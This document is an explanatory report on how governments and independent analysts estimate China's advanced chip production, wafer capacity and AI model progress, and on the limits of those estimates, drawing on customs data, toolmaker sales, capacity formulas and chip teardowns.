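# How governments estimate a rival's chip production and AI progress, and how far the estimates can be trusted

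## What governments try to measure, and who does the measuring

Governments that compete over artificial intelligence try to estimate how many advanced chips a rival's factories can make, how much computing power the rival holds, and how well its AI models perform. Most of the public record concerns United States estimates of China. Since 2022 Washington has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it needs to know whether the restrictions work.

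The public sees only fragments of what governments find, such as a figure in testimony to Congress, a paragraph in a yearly report, or a test of a Chinese model. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that the competition is hard to judge partly because neither the American nor the Chinese government gains by disclosing its progress or constraints, and neither do their companies. Its true state therefore rarely shows until some event reveals it. The paper's example is R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, which came far closer to American models than many observers had expected.

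### Decisions that depend on the estimates

Export controls are the clearest example. In 2025 Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, asked the Trump administration to let it sell better chips to China, and used an estimate in its pitch. According to The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026), the company gave officials a report warning that its Chinese competitor Huawei had the flexibility to meet world demand for AI chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip from 2023 that earlier rules had blocked. The case for a ban depends on Huawei's output, because if China already makes plenty of good chips, a ban loses American sales and denies China little.

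Later decisions rely on intelligence more openly. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued a rule against remote use of advanced chips in third countries. That month the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would require the Director of National Intelligence to analyse the risks of an AI export licence at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants it.

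Military planners also want these estimates. Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd, then the nominee to lead the National Security Agency (NSA), told Congress that China was seeking advanced chips to speed its work on AI-enhanced weapons (Chalfant, 2026, *NSA pick warns of China pursuing AI chips for weapons*). Pentagon officials expect language models to help with cyber operations, military decisions and influence campaigns.

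Beliefs about the gap also affect how fast a country pushes its own AI work. A government that thinks it leads by two years can more easily pause for safety than one that thinks it leads by three months. In September 2026, while Americans argued over whether AI could end humanity, Trump wrote that the country was "leading China, and all others" and would continue to do so. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports this alongside comments from researchers at Chinese labs, who said they trailed the Americans by months or more. Some of them considered an existential threat a distant concern.

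### Production, computing power and capability

Chips made per year, total computing power held, and the capability of the models built with it are separate quantities, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Production is what a country's own industry makes in a year, while computing power is a stock that includes chips from every source. Chinese companies hold older Nvidia chips as well as domestic ones. Pentagon officials judged in December 2025 that smuggling networks had likely supplied American chips to DeepSeek and Huawei, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Companies can also use computing power in another country. Before the November rule, firms in places such as Southeast Asia bought the chips legally and rented them to Chinese customers, according to the consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced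 semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026). A count of Chinese factory output would miss this rented computing power, and so would a count of the chips in China.

Capability is what the finished models can do, and it does not track hardware closely. The US think tank RAND found in *Full Stack* (2025) that Chinese models were closing the gap with the best American ones even as export controls limited Chinese developers' computing power. Good engineering explains some of this, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, may explain more. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A lab that learns from a rival's model can get a given result with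 less computing power, so a strong Chinese model does not prove that China has a large hidden stock of chips.

There is no agreed unit for comparing AI capability. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3 percent. American analysts usually prefer capability lag, the time between a leading model's release and a rival's release of one that performs as well. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) cites some estimates of three to six months and another of about seven. The two kinds of figure cannot be converted into each other, because the time that a few points on a test represent depends on how fast scores are rising. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders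 can use. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it has not released, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than the public one.

### How an AI chip is made

AI chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, in factories called fabs. A fab's machines print a pattern on the wafer with light, a step called lithography, then etch material away, deposit new material and repeat the cycle for dozens of layers. Advanced fabs use two kinds of lithography machine, DUV (deep ultraviolet) and EUV (extreme ultraviolet). EUV machines are more advanced, and export rules bar their sale to China. Chinese fabs can make fine patterns with DUV machines by printing a single layer in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for error.

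A process node is a generation of this technology, named in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm). The names no longer match any length on the chip, but a smaller number means denser circuits. Wafer capacity is the number of wafers a fab can start in a month, and the figure is most useful when it covers one node. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's chips, reported capacity of about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up from about 1.02 million a year earlier. That total includes SMIC's older nodes, which make chips for ordinary electronics, so it gives very little information about AI chips.

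After the last layer, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into dies, the individual pieces of patterned silicon. AI dies are large, and a wafer holds only about sixty of the biggest. Some dies have fatal flaws, and yield is the share that work. It affects output as much as the number of wafers does. With sixty dies, a yield of 30 percent gives 18 good ones and a yield of 60 percent gives 36. Companies guard their yields closely, and an outsider who is wrong about yield by a factor of two will be wrong about output by the same factor.

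The working dies then go to a packaging plant, which mounts one or more of them on a common base beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of memory chips that feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Packaging has its own yield, since a bad joint can ruin good dies. A country can therefore have spare wafers and still make few AI chips because it lacks memory or packaging lines.

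Finished chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is misleading. Analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, which measure any AI chip against Nvidia's H100, a model from 2022. Two thousand chips at half the H100's speed make a thousand H100-equivalents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, made a similar comparison for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. He supposed that Huawei had made 800,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025, which is at the high end of the estimates, and calculated that they would equal 5.3 percent of the processing power of Nvidia's production that year. The Wire China points out that Nvidia's own warning to the government did not mention the difference in performance between the two companies' chips. Conversion is also imperfect, because a chip's usefulness depends on how fast it moves data as well as how fast it calculates, and a single ratio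 cannot capture both.

### Official estimators

Several parts of the US government estimate China's position, each for its own purpose. The intelligence agencies have the widest remit and the only access to secret collection. The National Intelligence Council, which works under the Director of National Intelligence, combines their findings. BIS needs estimates to decide what to control. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, gave Congress the best-known official figure, that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the bureau's mission is to safeguard critical American technology and supply chains. BIS therefore both enforces the controls and, at least in public, reports on whether they are working.

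The Pentagon has reported to Congress on China's military every year for twenty-five years. The latest edition, the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), puts China's stock of nuclear warheads in the low 600s and projects more than 1,000 by 2030. The report is less precise about AI. In a passage quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), it says that China narrowed the performance gap in language models during 2024, but not by how much. The report appeared in late December 2025, almost a year after the period that judgement covers.

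The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its mandate, set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, covers the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the spread of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It works with the intelligence agencies and BIS. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST. Developers provide unreleased models under voluntary agreements. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have signed one, so CAISI gets earlier and fuller access to American models than to Chinese ones.

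Less public information is available about efforts outside the United States. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models and has run a joint test with its American counterpart, but its published work covers how models behave and fail and doesn't estimate rivals' chip production.

China's assessments of the United States are even harder to see. They surely exist, since the Pentagon's report describes a Chinese military that measures its concepts and capabilities against the United States as the "strong enemy". Chinese officials mostly publish measurements of China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published its own index in its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021). In August 2025, the head of the National Data Administration said that China's total computing power was second only to that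 of the United States (Liang, *China's Ascent to Global Computing Power*, 2025). That claim covers the country's whole digital infrastructure, not just its advanced AI chips, so it cannot be compared directly with an American estimate in H100-equivalents.

### Outside estimators

Much of what the public knows comes from people without access to secret information. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, collects data on models, chips and computing power, and produced the seven-month estimate of China's lag. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, models the chip industry factory by factory and sells the results. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has calculated how various export decisions would change the balance of computing power. Rhodium Group, a consultancy known for its China research, scores countries on each layer of the AI supply chain in *Fighting Hubris in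 AI Strategy*. These groups usually disclose at least some of their assumptions, which officials seldom do.

The estimators are less independent of one another than they may seem, because they draw on much the same material: company accounts, trade records, disassembled chips, and conversations with people in the industry. When three of them agree, they may all be relying on one source.

Some estimators also have a stake in the answer. Nvidia estimated that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025, five times the official production figure, at a time when a strong Huawei helped Nvidia's case for exports. Gregory Allen, who studies chip controls, accused the company of trying to scare policymakers, but he supports the controls and so has a position in the same debate. A stake in the answer doesn't make an estimate wrong, but it is a good reason to ask for the inputs.

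### The threat assessment of March 2026

The intelligence agencies' main public statement is a yearly report that Congress requires by law. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) released the latest *Annual Threat Assessment* on 18 March, using information available as of 14 March. The assessment calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and says the most advanced research depends on advanced chips. It describes China as the most capable competitor and says China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. It adds that China is spreading AI at scale, at home and abroad, using its large talent pool, extensive data, government money and foreign partnerships.

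The pages on AI give no count of Chinese chips, no total for computing power, no measure of the gap between models, no sources and no confidence level. The agencies do give numbers on other subjects. They estimate that al-Qa'ida has between 15,000 and 28,000 members, and expect the number of missiles that can threaten the US homeland to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Elsewhere they use "probably" and "almost certainly" to show how certain they are, but the two sentences that assess China's place in AI have no such wording.

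The 2030 date doesn't require secret knowledge either. China's government published a plan in 2017 to become the world's primary AI innovation centre by that year, and the agencies had already cited 2030 in their 2025 edition, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Someone relying on news reports could have written the passage. The agencies may well hold far more detailed estimates, since the foreword offers policymakers additional information "in a classified setting".

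## Estimating how many wafers a rival's fabs can process

The March 2026 threat assessment gave no count of Chinese chips, so anyone who wants one has to estimate it from what the fabs can produce. The first step is to estimate wafer capacity at the nodes that can make AI chips, which in China means 7 nm and a little below. SMIC doesn't publish this figure, so analysts infer it from the fab buildings, the tools inside them, and whatever the companies and governments involved disclose.

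### Buildings

Satellite photographs are good for finding fabs and estimating when they were built. A fab is a large, distinctive building with a cleanroom (the dust-free hall where the tools stand), tanks of industrial gas and its own electrical substation. Pictures taken a few months apart show roughly when the builders finished the roof and tools could start to go in.

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, used commercial pictures mainly to see which fabs stand next to each other. Two of SMIC's fabs share a wafer bridge, an overhead track that carries wafers automatically between the buildings. One is on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American goods. The other officially runs only older processes and can import most tools freely. The track lets SMIC run the two formally separate fabs as one plant.

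Floor area is much harder to convert into a wafer estimate. It limits how many tools fit, and the substation limits how much power they can draw, but companies size both for the finished fab and may take years to fill it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, growth at CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips, depends on how many lithography machines it can get, not on cleanroom space. A photograph of a fab's roof also can't show whether the line underneath runs at 28 nm or 7 nm.

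### Customs records

China's customs service publishes imports of chipmaking tools by type, month and country of origin. The most informative figures are for lithography machines from the Netherlands, because ASML, the dominant maker, ships from there. According to the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, China imported 40 of these machines in 2019, 57 in 2020, 93 in 2021, 78 in 2022 and 176 in 2023.

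A unit count mixes advanced machines with simple ones, so analysts also look at price. Evertiq's *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%* reports that 16 Dutch machines worth $762.7 million, or about $48 million each, arrived in November 2023. Immersion scanners, the more capable DUV machines, print through a thin layer of water. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* reports a later estimate by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS) that China spent more than $13 billion on about 179 of them in 2024 and 2025, or at least $73 million each. The November shipment was therefore probably a mixture of immersion scanners and cheaper dry ones. Customs data also show roughly where the tools go. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) found tool imports concentrating in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing.

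Customs records show where a machine was shipped from, which has become a poor guide to who made it. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that in 2025 China imported about $2 billion of chipmaking equipment directly from the United States, $5.7 billion from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, where American toolmakers have factories. The market researcher TrendForce reports that the three largest American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years. Even if every tool from all three countries were American, the customs total would be about $8 billion less than those earnings. Servicing, spare parts and shipments from elsewhere may account for much of the difference.

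Exporting countries also publish trade statistics, so China would have trouble hiding a large legal purchase. Statistics Netherlands, for example, reported a 15 percent fall in goods exports to China in the first half of 2025, mainly in specialised machinery, according to NL Times' *Dutch exports to China are shrinking*.

### Toolmakers' sales

The best public data on tools came from the companies that make them. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, draws on figures that five toolmakers supplied on request. The five, which hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market, sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in 2024, or 39 percent of their revenue. China's share of the immersion scanners ASML sold, counted in units, rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024.

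CTS estimates that China imported 343 immersion scanners from 2012 to early 2026, excluding those that went to foreign-owned fabs. About 270 are one model, the NXT:1980i, which can make 7 nm chips. Tom's Hardware cautions that nobody can reconstruct the CTS numbers from ASML's published accounts, but the committee's unpublished data offer a partial check. ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024. The committee's data put China's share at 70 percent, or about 90 scanners, which matches the CTS figure for that year. This gives the CTS figure some support, though CTS may have calculated it from the committee's percentage.

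Sales figures don't show which fab ended up with a machine or whether it is in use, and some toolmakers don't publish any. Epoch AI calls equipment makers' sales a noisy signal and notes that EV Group, an important maker of wafer-bonding machines, is private.

### Filings, statistics and databases

SMIC's quarterly results break revenue down by country and by type of product, but neither breakdown shows 7 nm separately. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC used 97.3 percent of its capacity and earned 14.3 percent of its revenue from smartphones, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. Its total capacity of 1.12 million eight-inch equivalent wafers a month sets an upper limit on its advanced capacity. Advanced fabs use twelve-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of eight-inch ones, so the total equals about 500,000 twelve-inch wafers a month. That total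 grew by about 44,000 over the previous year, so any larger increase in advanced capacity during that period would mean that SMIC had converted older lines.

Chinese companies disclose more about their specialty chip lines than about the advanced lines that matter more for these estimates. Hua Hong, the country's second-largest contract chipmaker, has plans on record for a specialty line of 55,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce. Its 7 nm line is known only from press reports, and heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* puts the line's capacity at several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Suppliers' filings can also hide who their customers are. Kharon, a firm that investigates sanctions risk, found that the Chinese company MaxOne made more than a third of its sales for three years running to a customer identified only as "Company B". Kharon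 suspects that this and similar disguised names refer to Huawei.

Official Chinese output statistics are little help in estimating wafer capacity. The National Bureau of Statistics counts integrated circuits by the piece, and the total runs to hundreds of billions a year. A chip for a remote control counts the same as an Ascend 910C, so Huawei could double its output without visibly changing the total. A survey that BIS began in early 2024 covers how far American companies rely on Chinese chips of older generations, so it helps show where China's mature capacity goes but not what its 7 nm lines can produce.

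Industry databases try to list every fab with its node and planned capacity. SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, put world capacity at 7 nm and below at 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 and expected 1.4 million in 2028, according to SMM's *SEMI*. These lists depend on company announcements and information from industry contacts, and in China both are becoming scarcer. American Affairs reports that in 2024 China's chip industry association advised its members to be careful when talking to foreigners. The Commerce Ministry later put TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, on its list of unreliable entities.

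### From a count of tools to a number of wafers

Tool counts are the only one of these sources that an outsider can turn into wafers by calculation. A wafer goes through each group of tools (lithography, etching, deposition, inspection) many times, and the slowest group sets the pace of the fab. So:

**capacity = the smallest value, over all tool groups, of (number of tools × wafers per hour × hours running) ÷ passes per wafer**

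The number of passes matters a great deal for Chinese fabs. A DUV immersion scanner can't print lines closer together than about 76 nm, centre to centre, in one exposure. To get finer lines, a fab prints coarse ones, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving the film from the two sides as a pair of finer lines. Doing this twice turns one line into four, which is called self-aligned quadruple patterning, and brings the theoretical limit down to about 19 nm. SemiAnalysis notes that Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, and SMIC both reached 7 nm this way, and that DUV could also print the tightest wiring on TSMC's 5 nm process, at 28 nm. The method requires extra exposures, because the fab has to trim the lines with further masks. In one published comparison, cited by Tom's Hardware, a DUV-only 7 nm process needs about 19 such masks up to the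 second layer of wiring, against about 10 for a version that uses EUV.

Take a fab with 12 immersion scanners that each expose 250 wafers an hour. A 30-day month has 720 hours. Suppose that a wafer needs 10 immersion passes at 28 nm, 30 at 7 nm and 45 at 5 nm. These are round numbers, since fabs keep the real ones to themselves. The scanners could then support this many wafers a month:

| Share of hours spent exposing wafers | 28 nm (10 passes) | 7 nm (30 passes) | 5 nm (45 passes) |
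|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 108,000 | 36,000 | 24,000 |
| 70% | 151,000 | 50,000 | 34,000 |
| 90% | 194,000 | 65,000 | 43,000 |

The same machines process a third as many wafers at 7 nm as at 28 nm. At 7 nm, running them 90 percent of the time instead of 50 percent almost doubles output, and outsiders know less about running time than about any other input. Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* reports that the Chinese scanner maker SMEE says its dry machines achieve an operating rate above 92 percent. That is the company's own figure for a simpler kind of machine. A scanner that is ready to work isn't always exposing wafers that a customer will buy, because the fab also uses it for tests and for redoing bad exposures.

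An analyst then has to repeat the calculation for the other tool groups. Multiple patterning also adds deposition and etching passes, since each round of line-splitting needs a film laid down and etched back. If the fab's etching tools can handle only 30,000 wafers a month, the fab can make at most 30,000, even if its scanners could handle more.

Applied to all of China, the formula gives an implausibly high answer. At 70 percent running time and 30 passes per wafer, the country's 270 NXT:1980i scanners could support about 1.1 million wafers a month at 7 nm, more than SEMI's figure for the entire world in 2024. CTS made a similar but more cautious calculation. *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026), a Russian news report on the CTS study, says that one scanner, with the right supporting tools, could support more than 100,000 Ascend 910C-class chips a year. At that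 rate, 270 scanners could support more than 27 million chips a year, while even high estimates of Huawei's actual output in 2025 are around 800,000.

So the number of scanners isn't holding China back at present. Many of them make memory or older logic chips, and some may not be running at all. The total count therefore gives a ceiling that is far too high to be useful by itself, and the estimate depends on how many scanners the analyst assumes are used for 7 nm.

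### Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public model in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. They estimate SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and below as 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these estimates conservative.

Newer figures fall both above and below it. In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei cited sources who put China's output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) adds that some of the sources mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. The bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for 2025 and 50,000 to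 60,000 or more for 2026, and understood that China was aiming for 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Shilov, in *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, reads the UBS range as covering everything from 22/28 nm down and concludes that SMIC's 7 nm lines must produce considerably less. The UBS note refers only to "advanced" fabs. Its figure supports the SemiAnalysis model if UBS meant 7 nm, but fits better with Nikkei's figures if Shilov is right. The estimates also cover different companies, because Patel and colleagues count only SMIC, while Nikkei's target includes Hua Hong and several fabs linked to Huawei.

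Output can also lag behind capacity, because a line with its tools in place may still spend months on trial wafers. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to go from starting a wafer to finishing a packaged Ascend, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, so capacity added at the end of 2025 yields chips only in the second half of 2026. These lags could explain some of the gap between 20,000 and 45,000, but probably not all of it. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC as a whole was running at 93.7 percent of capacity by the second quarter of 2026. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes a queue of customers for its 7 nm lines, so it would be odd for SMIC to leave more than half of those lines idle.

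The public evidence supports an estimate of 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month for the start of 2026. The figures for 2027 are either forecasts or Beijing's targets.

### Stockpiled and diverted tools

Chinese companies bought large amounts of chipmaking equipment before each round of controls. In December 2023, the month before Dutch restrictions took effect, China's imports of this equipment were worth almost three times as much as a year earlier. In *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, Sander Tordoir of the Centre for European Reform attributed the rise to a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt matching controls six months after Washington, if at all, and that Chinese buyers place rush orders in between.

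When a country stockpiles chipmaking tools, its imports no longer track its capacity. A scanner that arrived in 2024 may sit in a warehouse and join a 7 nm line in 2027, so capacity can keep rising after imports fall. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025 and 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026, but an analyst who took this to mean that China's expansion had ended could be badly wrong.

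Stored and ageing machines need parts and engineers. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would ban both new sales of immersion scanners to China and the servicing of those already installed there, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*. Chinese fabs have been preparing for such a ban with outside engineers and grey-market parts. A ban would probably reduce the machines' running time, and with it the capacity of every fab that depends on ASML.

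Diversion is harder to track. For years the American licence requirement for the NXT:1980i applied only to certain advanced fabs, such as SMIC's 7 nm site, so other Chinese fabs could order the machine for older chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. A buyer could move the machine to a restricted fab, or process that fab's wafers on it. According to TrendForce, one aim of the MATCH Act is to stop this kind of diversion.

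The US government knows more about this than outside analysts, because companies have to tell BIS what they want to ship and to whom. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024, and BIS approved 110 and refused 22. The data given to the committee did not list the items, though BIS has that information. But a licence application gives the intended use at the time of sale, and BIS can find out that an item was later moved only through inspection or intelligence.

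### Fabs linked to Huawei

A count of SMIC's fabs leaves out plants that Huawei appears to direct without openly owning them. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, warned that Huawei had acquired two plants and was building three more, according to *China and Huawei building underground semiconductor railroad, warns industry body* (2023). DIGITIMES's *Huawei's shadow fabs* (2025) names the companies Pengxin Micro, SwaySure and Pensun. American documents list Pengxin Micro as Pengxinwei or PXW, and Pensun as Pengxinxu or PST, so an analyst could count the same fab twice.

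The evidence for the link includes both ownership and location. The House committee traced PXW, SwaySure, PST and SiCarrier, a toolmaker close to Huawei, to one investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen. In the sales data, SwaySure, PST and SiEn, all of which the committee ties to Huawei, were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers. Washington put the three firms on the Entity List only in December 2024. Satellite pictures that Patel and colleagues published in 2024 show the cleanroom of Pengjin, then unlisted, being built across the street from PXW, which was already on the list.

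Patel and colleagues estimated that the Huawei fab network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would have made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. That spending can't be converted directly into a number of 7 nm wafers, because SwaySure makes memory and other plants in the group make specialty chips. In 2025 the same firm cited reports that the Huawei fabs could together out-produce SMIC by the following year. In 2026 people were still discussing what two new plants could do "once fully operational". They may be the largest item missing from estimates of SMIC's capacity, or they may be late. Nobody has published a wafer count for them.

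### Home-made tools

Customs records and foreign toolmakers' accounts both miss equipment made in China. Domestic companies supplied 35 percent of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Their share was above 40 percent in etching and thin-film deposition and 18 percent in lithography, where they mostly supplied machines for older chips and packaging. A count of foreign tools is therefore becoming a poor guide to China's etching capacity, but it still covers nearly all of the country's immersion scanners.

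That could change slowly. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, planned to make about five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, using imported Japanese parts. The 2026 machines are for testing on production lines and will add almost nothing to output. Bits&Chips guesses in *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* that a Chinese scanner now processes only a handful of wafers an hour, against about 100 for a commercially viable machine and more than 300 for ASML's best. If each wafer needs 30 passes and the scanners run 70 percent of the time, 20 scanners would support about 1,700 wafers a month at five wafers an hour and about 34,000 at 100. Output therefore depends much more on the scanners' speed, which the manufacturer hasn't disclosed, than on the number delivered, which the press reports.

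### Phone chips on the same lines

An exact figure for SMIC's 7 nm capacity would not show how many AI chips it can make, because SMIC uses the same family of processes for Huawei's Kirin phone processors. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that demand for phone chips has grown since Huawei returned to 5G handsets. Phone chips are also easier to make, because a small die is much less likely to contain a flaw. A recent Kirin measures 137 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, while each of the two main dies in an Ascend 910C measures about 665. Patel and colleagues concluded in 2025 that this led SMIC to give only a relatively small share of its advanced capacity to Ascend.

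That share can change much faster than a fab can expand. By their estimate, a single-digit percentage of SMIC's advanced capacity would be enough for more than a million Ascend dies. Other Chinese phone makers can still order processors from TSMC, so Huawei could cut its own phone production without causing a phone shortage in China. An outside observer would see no new buildings or tools, only fewer Huawei phones on sale some months later.

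## What taking a chip apart can show

Huawei's phones are also evidence about the fabs that supply it. Anyone can buy one, take out the processor and measure it, and companies such as TechInsights do this as a business. A teardown is the best public evidence of which process a Chinese fab has got working, but it reveals much less about how many chips the fab makes.

### How a teardown works

Technicians start with the markings on the outside of each package, which often identify the maker. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) used a part number to identify Samsung memory in one Huawei phone, and in another they found memory that CXMT had packaged in the 45th week of 2025. Their paper, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, is the first public report from SemiAnalysis's own teardown laboratory. X-ray scans show how the parts fit together before anyone cuts into them.

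The technicians then expose the die and photograph it, which gives its area and layout. To identify the manufacturing process, they have to measure individual transistors, which are too small for an optical microscope, so they cut thin slices through the die and examine them with an electron microscope. In a modern transistor, current runs along an upright ridge of silicon called a fin, and a gate that crosses the fin switches the current on and off. Analysts measure the spacing between neighboring fins, between neighboring gates, and between the wires just above them.

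They compare these distances with those in chips whose origin they already know. According to Wccftech, TechInsights matched Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor to N+2, SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process, because its smallest features were the same size as those in an earlier N+2 chip. Distances that match no earlier chip suggest a new process.

The slices cover a tiny part of the die, and some are only a few hundred nanometres wide. Ahmad and Wagner aimed one cut at graphics circuits but found a strange pattern of fins, and an X-ray analysis of the materials showed that they had cut into a neighbouring block of memory. They treat their fin measurements as approximate and trust the differences between two chips more.

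A longer study can reconstruct how the fab made each layer. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* covers the complete set of lithography masks. That information would help replace the guessed number of passes per wafer in a capacity calculation. TechInsights sells the details to subscribers.

Taking a chip apart can't show the yield, the share of dies that work, because faulty dies never leave the factory. Estimates of manufacturing cost therefore have to assume a yield. *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro*, by the market research firm Yole Group, gives a cost for a Huawei processor that Yole calculated from its physical analysis and an assumed yield.

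### The Mate 60

Huawei lost access to TSMC in late 2020 and turned to Qualcomm processors limited to 4G. In October 2022 the United States introduced rules meant to stop Chinese fabs from making logic chips at about 14 nm and below. At the end of August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, which used a new Huawei processor, the Kirin 9000s.

TechInsights had a result within 24 hours. The die measured 107 square millimetres, 2 percent larger than the Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made for Huawei at 5 nm. TechInsights identified SMIC as the manufacturer from features on the die. The circuit dimensions were smaller than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but larger than those of 5 nm chips, and TechInsights then used the gate, fin and wire spacings to classify the chip as 7 nm.

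A few weeks later Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a House hearing that the United States had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips "at scale", according to South China Morning Post's *China's adoption of AI isn't as great as Washington fears*. The teardown didn't contradict her, because it showed that SMIC could make the chip but not in what quantity. Phone sales could have given a minimum for production, because every phone contains a working die, but even large sales would have proved little about capacity. Roughly 600 dies of this size fit on a 300 mm wafer. If half of them worked, a million phones would need about 3,300 wafers, which a line running 20,000 wafers a month could process in five days.

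Her statement was still a poor guide to what came next, because Huawei released two more processors on the same N+2 process over the following years. The 7 nm result was also less new than the reaction suggested. Ahmad and Wagner note that SemiAnalysis had reported SMIC shipping chips from N+1, its first 7 nm process, in 2022. The phone added proof that SMIC could make a large, complicated consumer chip at 7 nm and that Huawei was willing to build its main product around it.

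### The Ascend 910C and the die stockpile

TSMC made many of the dies in Huawei's AI chips, though SMIC had seemed the likely supplier after the Mate 60. TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B in 2024 and found a die from TSMC, which American rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC stopped shipping to the companies that had been ordering on Huawei's behalf and began an internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* names the intermediary as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer.

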